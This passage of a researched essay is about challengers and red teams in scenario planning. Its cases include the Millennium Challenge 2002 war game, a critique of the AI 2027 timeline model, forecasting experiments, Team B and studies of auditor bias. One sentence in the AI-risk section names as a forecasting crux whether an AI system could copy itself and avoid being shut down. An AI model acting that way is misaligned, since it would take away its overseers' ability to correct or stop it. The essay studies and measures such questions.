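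Wack's criteria leave room for a poor choice because the planner decides who counts as remarkable, and "worth listening to" can come to mean pleasant to listen to. A guest can have original ideas about technology or culture and still agree with the company about the one premise its strategy needs. The managers then enjoy a stimulating day, but nobody challenges the plan. Shell may not have made this mistake, but a company copying its approach could. As a precaution, somebody other than the scenarios' author should choose the guests, ask candidates what they think of the highest-ranked premises before inviting them, and make sure that at least one guest thinks one of those premises is false.

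Leaders may reject scenarios that challenge their premises, even when the team was well chosen. In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, the home of its human spaceflight programme, asked for a 20-year strategy. The planners deliberately chose a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the leadership. In one of the team's three scenarios, the center connected NASA with commercial and foreign partners, which challenged the premise that the center would continue to dominate human spaceflight. Many of its leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, organised around destinations in space, as their strategies had always been.

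The idea of connecting partners nevertheless caught on during and after the retreat. The center later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. The case comes from a study led by a NASA insider of more than three decades, and Chermack and colleagues take it as evidence that scenarios can change thinking even after leaders reject them. That may be right, but companies were also entering human spaceflight during those years, and the center might have adopted the idea without the team. A written reply in 2006 would at least have shown which of the team's arguments the leaders had rejected and why.

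### Millennium Challenge 2002

In a played exercise, a challenger can attack a premise by acting as though it were false. In the summer of 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game set in 2007 that combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* states that the exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly through superior information. The American side, Blue, had 350 people, and the opposing side, Red, had 90. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who distrusted the new concepts, led Red.

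General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, personally picked Van Riper and later said he had done so because Van Riper was controversial. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that Van Riper had also played in the previous year's game. Its controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never known where they were. He objected when the command told Congress that the game had supported its ideas, and the command promised him that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play.

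Early in the new game, Blue issued an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first, using speedboats full of explosives and missiles launched from land, ships and aircraft. By Zenko's count, the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. Red had also communicated by courier and signal light instead of by radio, which Blue had expected to intercept. The premise that the enemy would wait to be attacked had failed, as had the premise that Blue would see an attack coming.

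The controllers restored the sunk fleet. Kernan gave reasons at a Pentagon briefing that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Live troops were waiting to practise a landing, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. The live ships had to stay in fixed lanes near the coast, and the simulation had moved the rest of the fleet to match, much closer to Red than the navy would normally sail. The controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' defences because they had started firing at commercial traffic. The blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes a simpler argument from General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that nobody learns anything from a force that dies on the first day and sits idle for the next 13.

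These are good reasons to restart the game and to avoid treating the 19 ships as an estimate of what such an attack would do to a real fleet. But the strike still provided evidence about the concept. Major General Dean Cash, who was in charge of developing it, told the same briefing that the new intelligence tool had failed. He could see Red's attack coming because he was watching both sides, and Blue's commander sensed it, but the staff using the tool had no idea.

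The later restrictions are harder to defend. Van Riper listed them in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), with the controllers' explanations and his own rating of how much each one would distort the assessment. The controllers based Blue's ship losses on what Blue needed to continue, and ruled that it had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. One version of the night-time rules let only Blue start a fight on land. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red's air defences had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. Later, when Blue could not muster enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers had Red script a surrender on two of them.

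Van Riper considered some of these complaints more serious than others. He thought one-sided news coverage within the game would have only a minor influence on the assessment, whereas the loss of a thinking enemy would have a very significant one. Any challenger could rate complaints this way, so that the sponsor knows which to answer first.

Red's requests to use chemical weapons show why the answers should be in writing. Van Riper asked first, and the exercise director refused because the move did not suit the character Van Riper was playing. Three days later Red's chief of staff, by then acting as commander in his place, asked again. This time the explanation was that Blue's response would have involved information too secret for the exercise. Kernan told reporters that there was no time to wait for contaminated ground to clear. All three reasons may have been true, but a challenger who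 hears a different reason each time can't tell which constraint is real, or whether a different move would be allowed.

Scripting a game to fit a schedule is normal, but it becomes a problem when the sponsor counts the outcome as evidence. The plan for analysing the experiment defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not mention abandoning it. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result beforehand, and he told the briefing that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. According to Zenko, officials made the stronger claim that every major concept had been validated. The command's report described the experiment as its most extensive and realistic assessment so far. Zenko writes that the report also admitted that "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory.

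Van Riper arrived after the command had fixed the concept, the calendar and the landing. Cash told reporters that Van Riper had confused an opposing force, which fights the side using a concept, with a red team, which attacks the concept from the day someone starts writing it. The distinction is sound and is a reason to have both. A challenger can attack an idea on paper while it is still easy to change, and an opponent can later expose problems the challenger missed. Van Riper was the opponent but wanted a challenger's influence. As Zenko points out, he had also set out to win outright and expose the concepts' weaknesses, so neither side came to the game with an open mind.

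The sponsor could overrule Van Riper at every point, and he stepped down as Red's commander after six days. He gave senior officers six copies of his report and, Zenko says, never received any feedback, although Kernan told reporters that his staff were assessing it. The public had to wait until 2024 for a partly censored version, eleven years after a request described in the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered, but Anderson had been on the Red team and was not a neutral judge. B. B. Bell, the general whose fleet Van Riper sank, said that everyone had learned from it, and he later set up at least 20 red teams.

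A sponsor with live troops waiting to take part will always need some power to reset a game. It can agree beforehand on what it may reset and why, and keep the original result in the record. It should also agree not to count later rounds as support for a premise that failed before the reset.

### AI 2027 and an uninvited critic

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 with appendices and computer code meant to support its dates. The project said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, although some saw only parts. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal, and who claimed no expertise in AI, examined one appendix and its roughly 300 lines of code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected more to the structure of the model than to its particular numbers.

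The appendix forecast when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods started from the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters set this at 15 minutes at the start of 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to each further doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

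On that curve, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months, which never exceeds 45 months. The first ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by about a thousand, take 29 months. The next ten take about ten months, and all later doublings, however many, take less than six months in total. The starting point therefore hardly matters. An AI limited to nanosecond-long tasks would still reach any finite horizon within four years. titotal accepted that such a curve could serve as an approximation over a short period, and the model did switch to another method beyond a threshold. But he found little reason to choose this curve, and the original model allowed no uncertainty about the 10% figure.

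He then fitted two curves to the historical measurements, and both matched them closely. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He argued that with only 11 data points, a model with six or more adjustable parameters could support almost any conclusion.

Another objection concerned the assumption, built into every version of the forecast, that AI would speed up AI research. Because this speed-up applied to all the curves, even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially, and comparing the curves could not show how much the assumption mattered. The same formula, applied to earlier years, also implied a much larger speed-up since 2022 than one of the forecasters had himself estimated.

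Some of the problems were in how the authors had presented their work. Two of them had shared a graph as a picture of the forecast, but it did not come from the model. The second method appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of research engineering tasks, but the code actually used dates that the forecasters had chosen. titotal at first called this a falsehood. He withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, though he still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression.

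Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He then replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on AI 2027. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, promised to correct the unclear passages, and dropped an argument for faster growth that titotal had shown to support slower growth. They also awarded him $500. But they defended adjusting a forecast by judgement and kept their main conclusion that such an AI coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. An updated model still gave it a roughly 25% to 40% chance by the end of that year, with median dates of 2029 and 2030. They first wrote that the critique would not change their overall median much, and later added that it might.

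The main disagreement was about what to do when data are scarce. titotal wanted a simple model that stayed close to the measurements. Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted to include every factor they thought important, even if they had to estimate some by intuition. Their position is reasonable, because leaving a factor out also amounts to a guess about it. But it makes the forecast depend largely on their judgement, and they conceded that they had not said so prominently. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a third-party assessment, welcomes the challenge but finds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The forecast date could still prove right even if the model behind it is flawed.

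It is also hard to tell exactly which changes titotal was responsible for. The authors had put the updated model online on 8 June, with uncertainty about the 10% now included, and titotal published on 19 June. He had been writing to them for weeks before that, so his questions may have prompted some of the improvements. Their reply makes the credit clear for the graph and the dropped argument, but settling the rest would have required a dated log of changes and reasons.

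He had no sponsor who could stop him, and readers could compare his objections with the reply. Van Riper's readers could not do that for two decades. The authors still decided which objections to accept, but they had to do it in public. Because he was independent, however, his objections came only after publication. Almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks of its launch, and many of them will never have seen a correction. A group that wants objections like his before it publishes should give a challenger the text, the code and enough time to run the code.

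## Measuring whether challenge improves foresight

After titotal's critique, AI 2027 corrected a graph and dropped an argument. These changes improved the write-up, but they don't show that the forecast became more accurate, and nobody can check that until the forecast dates have passed. Most scenario exercises are even harder to assess, because they describe several futures without giving a probability for any of them, so events can't prove them wrong.

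### What could count as an improvement

A challenger could still improve such an exercise in at least four ways.

| Improvement | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | Count the distinct outcomes, and see later whether events fell among them | A group can add outcomes that make no difference to the decision |
| Fewer shared premises | List what every scenario assumes, before and after the challenge | The list omits premises that nobody noticed |
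| Changed decisions | Compare the recommendations before and after | The new decision may be worse |
| Better-calibrated forecasts | Ask for probabilities and compare them with what happens | Answers can take years, and a group may pick easy questions |

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen. Scenario authors who refuse to put a probability on a whole future can usually put one on one of its premises, so this measure can be used for them too.

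Researchers have studied coverage, changes of judgement and the accuracy of forecasts, but rarely in scenario exercises with an appointed challenger. Nobody seems to have counted shared premises before and after a challenge. This is odd, because the count would take little work and is the measure closest to a challenger's purpose.

### Coverage in intelligence reports

After their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, US intelligence agencies made much more use of "structured analytic techniques", which are step-by-step methods of organising analysis. Several of them, such as devil's advocacy and the key assumptions check, are forms of challenge. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), found that none of the agencies routinely measured whether the techniques worked.

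A pilot review then covered 63 intelligence papers: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, and 20 from a mix of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Only 18 showed any sign of a structured technique. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to describe one future in which current trends continued.

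This evidence is weaker than it sounds because many of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper with alternative scenarios contains more outcomes by definition. The reviewers could also see which papers used a technique when they judged them, and they did not test whether the predictions came true. They presented the pilot to illustrate how a larger review could work.

One of the CIA papers set a Team A against a Team B but did not record whether the analysts disagreed or were only playing the parts. Readers who know the laboratory studies of dissent would want to know that first. Another paper listed four assumptions behind a widely held judgement, gave the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if the judgement were wrong. An agency that kept such a list for every paper could count shared premises with little extra work.

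Artner and colleagues found only a few experiments on accuracy, with mixed results. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, comparing several hypotheses against all the evidence reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis, but only among people with no professional intelligence background. In 2005, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate.

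Defenders of scenarios answer Tetlock by pointing out that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. That is a fair reply, but anyone who gives it should also stop citing scenarios that came true as successes and say which other measure they would accept.

### Experts' judgement before and after scenarios

The best field evidence on decisions comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. Two of these measured confidence, with opposite results. Business students gave wider forecast ranges after using scenarios, which suggests less confidence, while psychology undergraduates became more confident than a control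 group.

Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops in the United States for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Each host was deciding how to invest in freight infrastructure for the next 30 years and chose experts to advise it, including owners of freight companies and government planners. At the state department and the port, the experts first said whether the host should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, so that each group had a similar mix of organisation types. The experts discussed their own scenario and answered again. They then saw all the scenarios and answered a third time.

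Between the first questionnaire and the last, 189 of 343 answers changed at the state department (55%) and 198 of 285 at the port (69%), counting changes in either confidence or recommendation. Yet the experts' average confidence at the port was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, so someone who measured only that average would have concluded that the day had no effect.

How experts changed their answers depended on which scenario they had received. At the port, experts changed 62 answers about investments that their own group had found useful in its scenario, and 39 of those became more favourable. They changed another 70 about investments that their group had found wasteful, and 48 of those became less favourable. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore has a lot of power, since a scenario built on a false premise would presumably sway experts as readily as a sound one.

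The experts who were most certain at the start changed their answers least often. At both sites, only about 36% of their answers changed after the single scenario, compared with about three-quarters of everyone else's. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because a person who is already completely certain can't become more so. But a challenger would probably find the same pattern when attacking a premise the group thinks is safe.

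At the federal agency, the researchers asked about flexibility instead. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of answers that favoured committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. The share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This result is the most relevant to decisions, because an organisation that doubts its premises ought to want more flexibility.

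None of the workshops had a control group, because the hosts wanted to use the advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might also have changed many answers. The flexibility result rests on 351 pairs of answers from 27 people, and the statistical test treated the answers as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. Unlike executives, the experts were not accountable for their recommendations.

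Nearly a decade later, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) still described experiments on scenario planning as extremely rare. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, they blame this partly on a belief among researchers that an experiment removes the complexity that scenarios are meant to address. They disagree, because one can test part of a process without claiming that it explains the whole, as medical researchers do when they test one of a patient's several treatments.

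A researcher can't easily assign half of a company's executives to a scenario exercise and keep them from talking to the other half. Students are easier to assign, but they may have no experience of the decision. In the best-known experiment, business students answered questions such as how many medals a country would win at the next Olympics. Derbyshire and colleagues would call an experiment "gold standard" only if it both sampled participants at random and assigned them at random, and they think no scenario experiment has done both. They propose running an experiment in a real company and repeating it in several others, because they expect a genuine effect to appear to some degree in many of them.

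To measure a challenger's effect, it seems better to compare whole exercises than individual participants, because a challenger confronts a whole group that then produces one joint document. One proposal is to measure the effect on individuals, because people have to change their minds before a company changes its strategy. That makes sense for scenario planning in general.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

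If people give probabilities, researchers can measure how much a challenge changes their estimates. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle the question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 on whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The 11 concerned participants were specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community.

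The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls.

| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% is doubtful evidence of persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. They might have lowered their estimates without talking to any sceptics.

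Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Much of the remaining disagreement came from broader outlooks. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought about what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

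This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a challenger will persuade a group by argument. But convergence is a poor measure of success, because two groups can agree on a wrong number. The participants identified premises that divided them, such as how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and a scenario team could use those. The project also can't show how a less committed group would respond, because it had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly.

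*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from an earlier, larger tournament held in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall and that both underestimated AI progress, even though they had argued about AI for months. A challenger from either group would have held different beliefs from the other group but probably made the same error on this point.

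Scientists who collaborate with opponents seem to change their minds more than the forecasters did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of those asked said they had updated their beliefs to some degree, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. These are recollections, and people may like to remember themselves as open-minded. But scientists in such projects often design a study together and see its results, whereas the forecasters had to argue about events decades away, so new evidence may change minds more than longer discussion does.

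### Team B and the Soviet threat

Outsiders can also push an estimate in the wrong direction. In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of advisers from outside the agencies, found weaknesses in the official estimates of Soviet strength and proposed that independent experts write a competing assessment. William Colby, then director of Central Intelligence, refused, saying he found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could be more thorough. His successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted the proposal in 1976.

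The outsiders became known as Team B, and the CIA's analysts as Team A. Separate Team B panels examined Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became by far the best known. Its members had access to secret intelligence and did not have CIA careers to protect. However, Bush had chosen outsiders "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat" (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

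Pipes's panel complained that the CIA relied too much on hard data about weapons and thought too little about what Soviet leaders wanted. The objection was reasonable, since weapons are easier to count than intentions are to judge. But the panel also made factual claims, and historians have since been able to check some of them.

| Team B's view in 1976 | The later record |
|---|---|
| The CIA consistently underestimated the Soviet threat | Growth in Soviet military spending was slowing, and some CIA estimates were already too high |
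| The Soviet economy was large and expanding | It had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s |
| The Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |

The findings on spending come from Anne Cahn's history of the affair, which Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* summarises. They indicate that the CIA and its challengers both overestimated spending. An outsider who thought the CIA was exaggerating would have brought the estimate closer to the truth, but Pipes's panel had no such member.

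The panel also handled missing evidence badly. It looked for signs that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by some means other than sound and found none, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed such a system anyway. If a lack of evidence can support a premise, it is hard to know what could count against it. A challenger's premises therefore need the same scrutiny as the group's.

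Claims about Soviet intentions remain harder to score than claims about bombers. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) describes a study of Soviet documents by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. Podvig concluded that the build-up came mainly from the inertia of the arms industry and a lack of mechanisms to contain it. He added that the programmes were not benign and that the Soviet Union did want an advantage, or at least parity. Pipes was therefore right to see ambition, though he seems to have seen far more planning than there was.

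Judgements of the Team B exercise as a whole differ. The Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff wrote that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), a sympathetic introduction to excerpts from Team B's report, argues that US analysts still make some of the mistakes Team B identified, such as assessing each weapons programme in isolation. Both could be right, because a challenger can correctly describe how a group goes wrong and then offer a worse estimate.

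The choice of people seems to explain Team B's problems better than the concept does, although *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, blames the concept. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that outside experts could legitimately review the estimates, and credited Team B with some valid technical criticisms and useful procedural recommendations. It also found that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to decide whose estimates were correct.

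Pipes's panel was independent of the CIA in belief and authority, but its views suited the people who had pressed for a tougher assessment. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, promoted its report enthusiastically, while Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, condemned it. If challenges were measured by their influence, this one would count as a considerable success.

### Scoring a change of mind

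Probabilities let evaluators separate influence from accuracy. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose a group gives a premise a 0.9 probability of holding, and lowers it to 0.7 after hearing from a challenger.

| What happens | Score at 0.9 | Score at 0.7 | Effect of the change |
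|---|---|---|---|
| The premise fails | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 better |
| The premise holds | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 worse |

The gain when the premise fails is four times the loss when it holds, but the group expected the premise to hold. If a fraction *f* of such premises fail, gains and losses balance when 0.32 × *f* = 0.08 × (1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2, so the change improves the average score only if more than 20% fail. The average improves from 0.25 to 0.21 if 30% fail, but worsens from 0.09 to 0.13 if 10% fail, the rate the group first expected.

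A challenger who lowers every group's confidence by the same amount will improve the forecasts of overconfident groups but worsen those of groups that were already well calibrated. One failed premise can't show whether a group was overconfident. Even 20 premises may not be enough, because a group that correctly gives each premise a 0.9 probability of holding would still see four or more fail about 13% of the time, if failures are independent.

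The score also weights every premise equally, so a group can do well on nine minor premises and miss the one that would have reversed its recommendation. The group could give important premises more weight, provided it fixes the weights before anyone knows the outcomes. Premises that nobody wrote down get no score, and for those the organisation still needs the count of what its scenarios share.

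### A randomised test

An organisation that runs many scenario exercises could test whether its challengers help by assigning them to exercises at random. Before the draw, each group would submit its draft scenarios, its recommendation, and probabilities for perhaps ten premises that will clearly have held or failed by a fixed date. Someone outside the groups should write some of these premises, or each group will choose the ones it feels safe about. All the premises should concern things the organisation can't influence, because a group that takes a warning seriously may prevent the failure it was warned about.

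Half of the groups would then receive a challenger. The others would get the same number of extra days to review their own drafts, so that the test could separate the effect of the challenge from the effect of the extra time. Afterwards every group would revise its scenarios and probabilities. Raters who don't know which groups had a challenger could immediately count outcomes and shared premises, and note whether the recommendation had changed.

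When scorers later assess accuracy, they should use the original premises, including any that a group dropped after the challenge, and keep the exercises in which the group ignored its challenger. Leaving those exercises out would make challengers look more effective than they are.

The main difficulty is running enough exercises. Suppose challengers improve the average Brier score by 0.04, as in the example where 30% of the premises fail, and that the improvement varies between exercises with a standard deviation of 0.10. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 100 exercises with a challenger and 100 without. Few organisations run that many, so several would have to pool their results. An organisation with 20 exercises could still learn something from the counts of premises and the changes in recommendations.

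Leaders may object to running an important exercise without a challenger. They could exempt the few exercises they care most about from random assignment, although the results might then not apply to those exercises. With enough exercises, they could also assign inside challengers to some groups and outside challengers to others, and see whether the inside challengers find fewer of the premises that later fail.

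## What payment by the reviewed organisation does to a reviewer

Nobody seems to have run a randomised comparison of inside and outside challengers, but researchers have studied other people paid by a party with an interest in their verdict, including pollution auditors, accountants and expert witnesses.

### Four routes to a lenient verdict

A paid reviewer can be lenient without anyone offering a bribe.

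| Route | What happens | Step it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The organisation hires reviewers who tend to approve, and doesn't rehire the others | Find: the person who would have noticed the flaw isn't there |
| Sincere bias | The reviewer comes to see the evidence as the organisation does | Find: the flaw no longer looks like a flaw |
| Withholding | The reviewer knows about a flaw and leaves it out | Report |
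| Softening | To keep future work or access, the reviewer describes the flaw too mildly to alarm anyone | Report, and therefore act |

A remedy for one route may do nothing for another. Protection from dismissal could help a reviewer who is withholding a finding, but not one who sincerely thinks a bad plan is safe. The routes also leave different traces. Comparing early and late drafts may reveal softening, and a withheld finding may still be in the reviewer's notes. Sincere bias leaves no such trace, so it can be detected only by having someone else examine the same evidence.

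A manager can also select lenient reviewers without bad intentions. A manager who asks for a "constructive" reviewer may want someone easy to work with and end up with someone who rarely objects.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to file a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and they let the regulator strike off auditors for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator believed the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review.

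Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. For about half of the plants they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
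- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both systems.

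| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors often reported plants as just inside the limit. For airborne particles, they put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. A reading slightly under the limit probably attracted less attention than a very low one. Auditors under the new system still placed too many plants in that range, but fewer than before.

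Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new system. (On a stricter measure, which subtracts the back-check readings, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, in a much smaller sample.) The 18-point difference is hard to explain by sincere bias, because an auditor who sincerely misjudges pollution should misjudge it under both systems. More likely, the auditors knew their numbers were doubtful and filed them because the plant could hire someone else the next year.

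### From honest reports to cleaner water

Average pollution at the plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

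But the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reporting changed behaviour only where somebody was likely to act on the report. A company that frees its challenger from every financial pressure could still ignore what the challenger finds.

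The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system received all four and the sample was too small to test each separately. Some may not work alone. Auditors could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their readings, and back-checks would achieve less if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. The evidence on separate effects is only suggestive. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, but the researchers had not randomised the timing. Audit firms that had recently been through a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too. An organisation that copies only the central payment can't cite the Gujarat experiment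 as proof that this will work.

### Forensic experts who knew their side

Someone else can check a pollution reading by measuring again. Psychologists who assess offenders for American courts have to use more judgement, as do people who review safety cases. In real trials, the psychologists' scores tend to favour the side that hired them. But this could be because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way.

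In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides themselves, so the sides could not select them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in exchange for paid consulting on what looked like a large batch of cases. Weeks later the experts returned for $400 a day, met a real attorney and scored offenders, believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. All 108 experts in fact scored the same four files.

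Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The bias was stronger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, where experts must judge whether someone is "glib", for example, than on a more structured instrument called the Static-99R. The difference on the Static-99R was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to a blog post about the study, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013). Some experts showed no bias.

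The experts earned a daily fee, so their pay didn't depend on the scores they gave. But the same blog post mentions that the consultation came with a hint of future work if it went well. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the client can change a score, but not whether the experts saw the offender differently or adjusted the score to be hired again. When the researchers later showed participants how their scores compared, most still thought the problem lay with other people, which favours the explanation that their bias was sincere. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie recalled that public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, while older and younger experts suspected each other.

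Bias from selection can also add to bias that develops after hiring. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who worked where the death penalty was legal. Of these, 140 would take a capital case from the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would refuse them all. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty most strongly. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The survey measured willingness rather than cases taken, but the results suggest that experts sort themselves before any lawyer chooses. A company looking for a safety reviewer may face a similar problem, because its harshest critics may never apply.

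Experts who arrive at the same score can report it differently, and checking only the score would not reveal this. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts who reported and interpreted scores differently depending on which side usually hired them. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were much more likely to compare an offender with a "high-risk" group, which makes the same score look more alarming.

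### Bias that the reviewer believes

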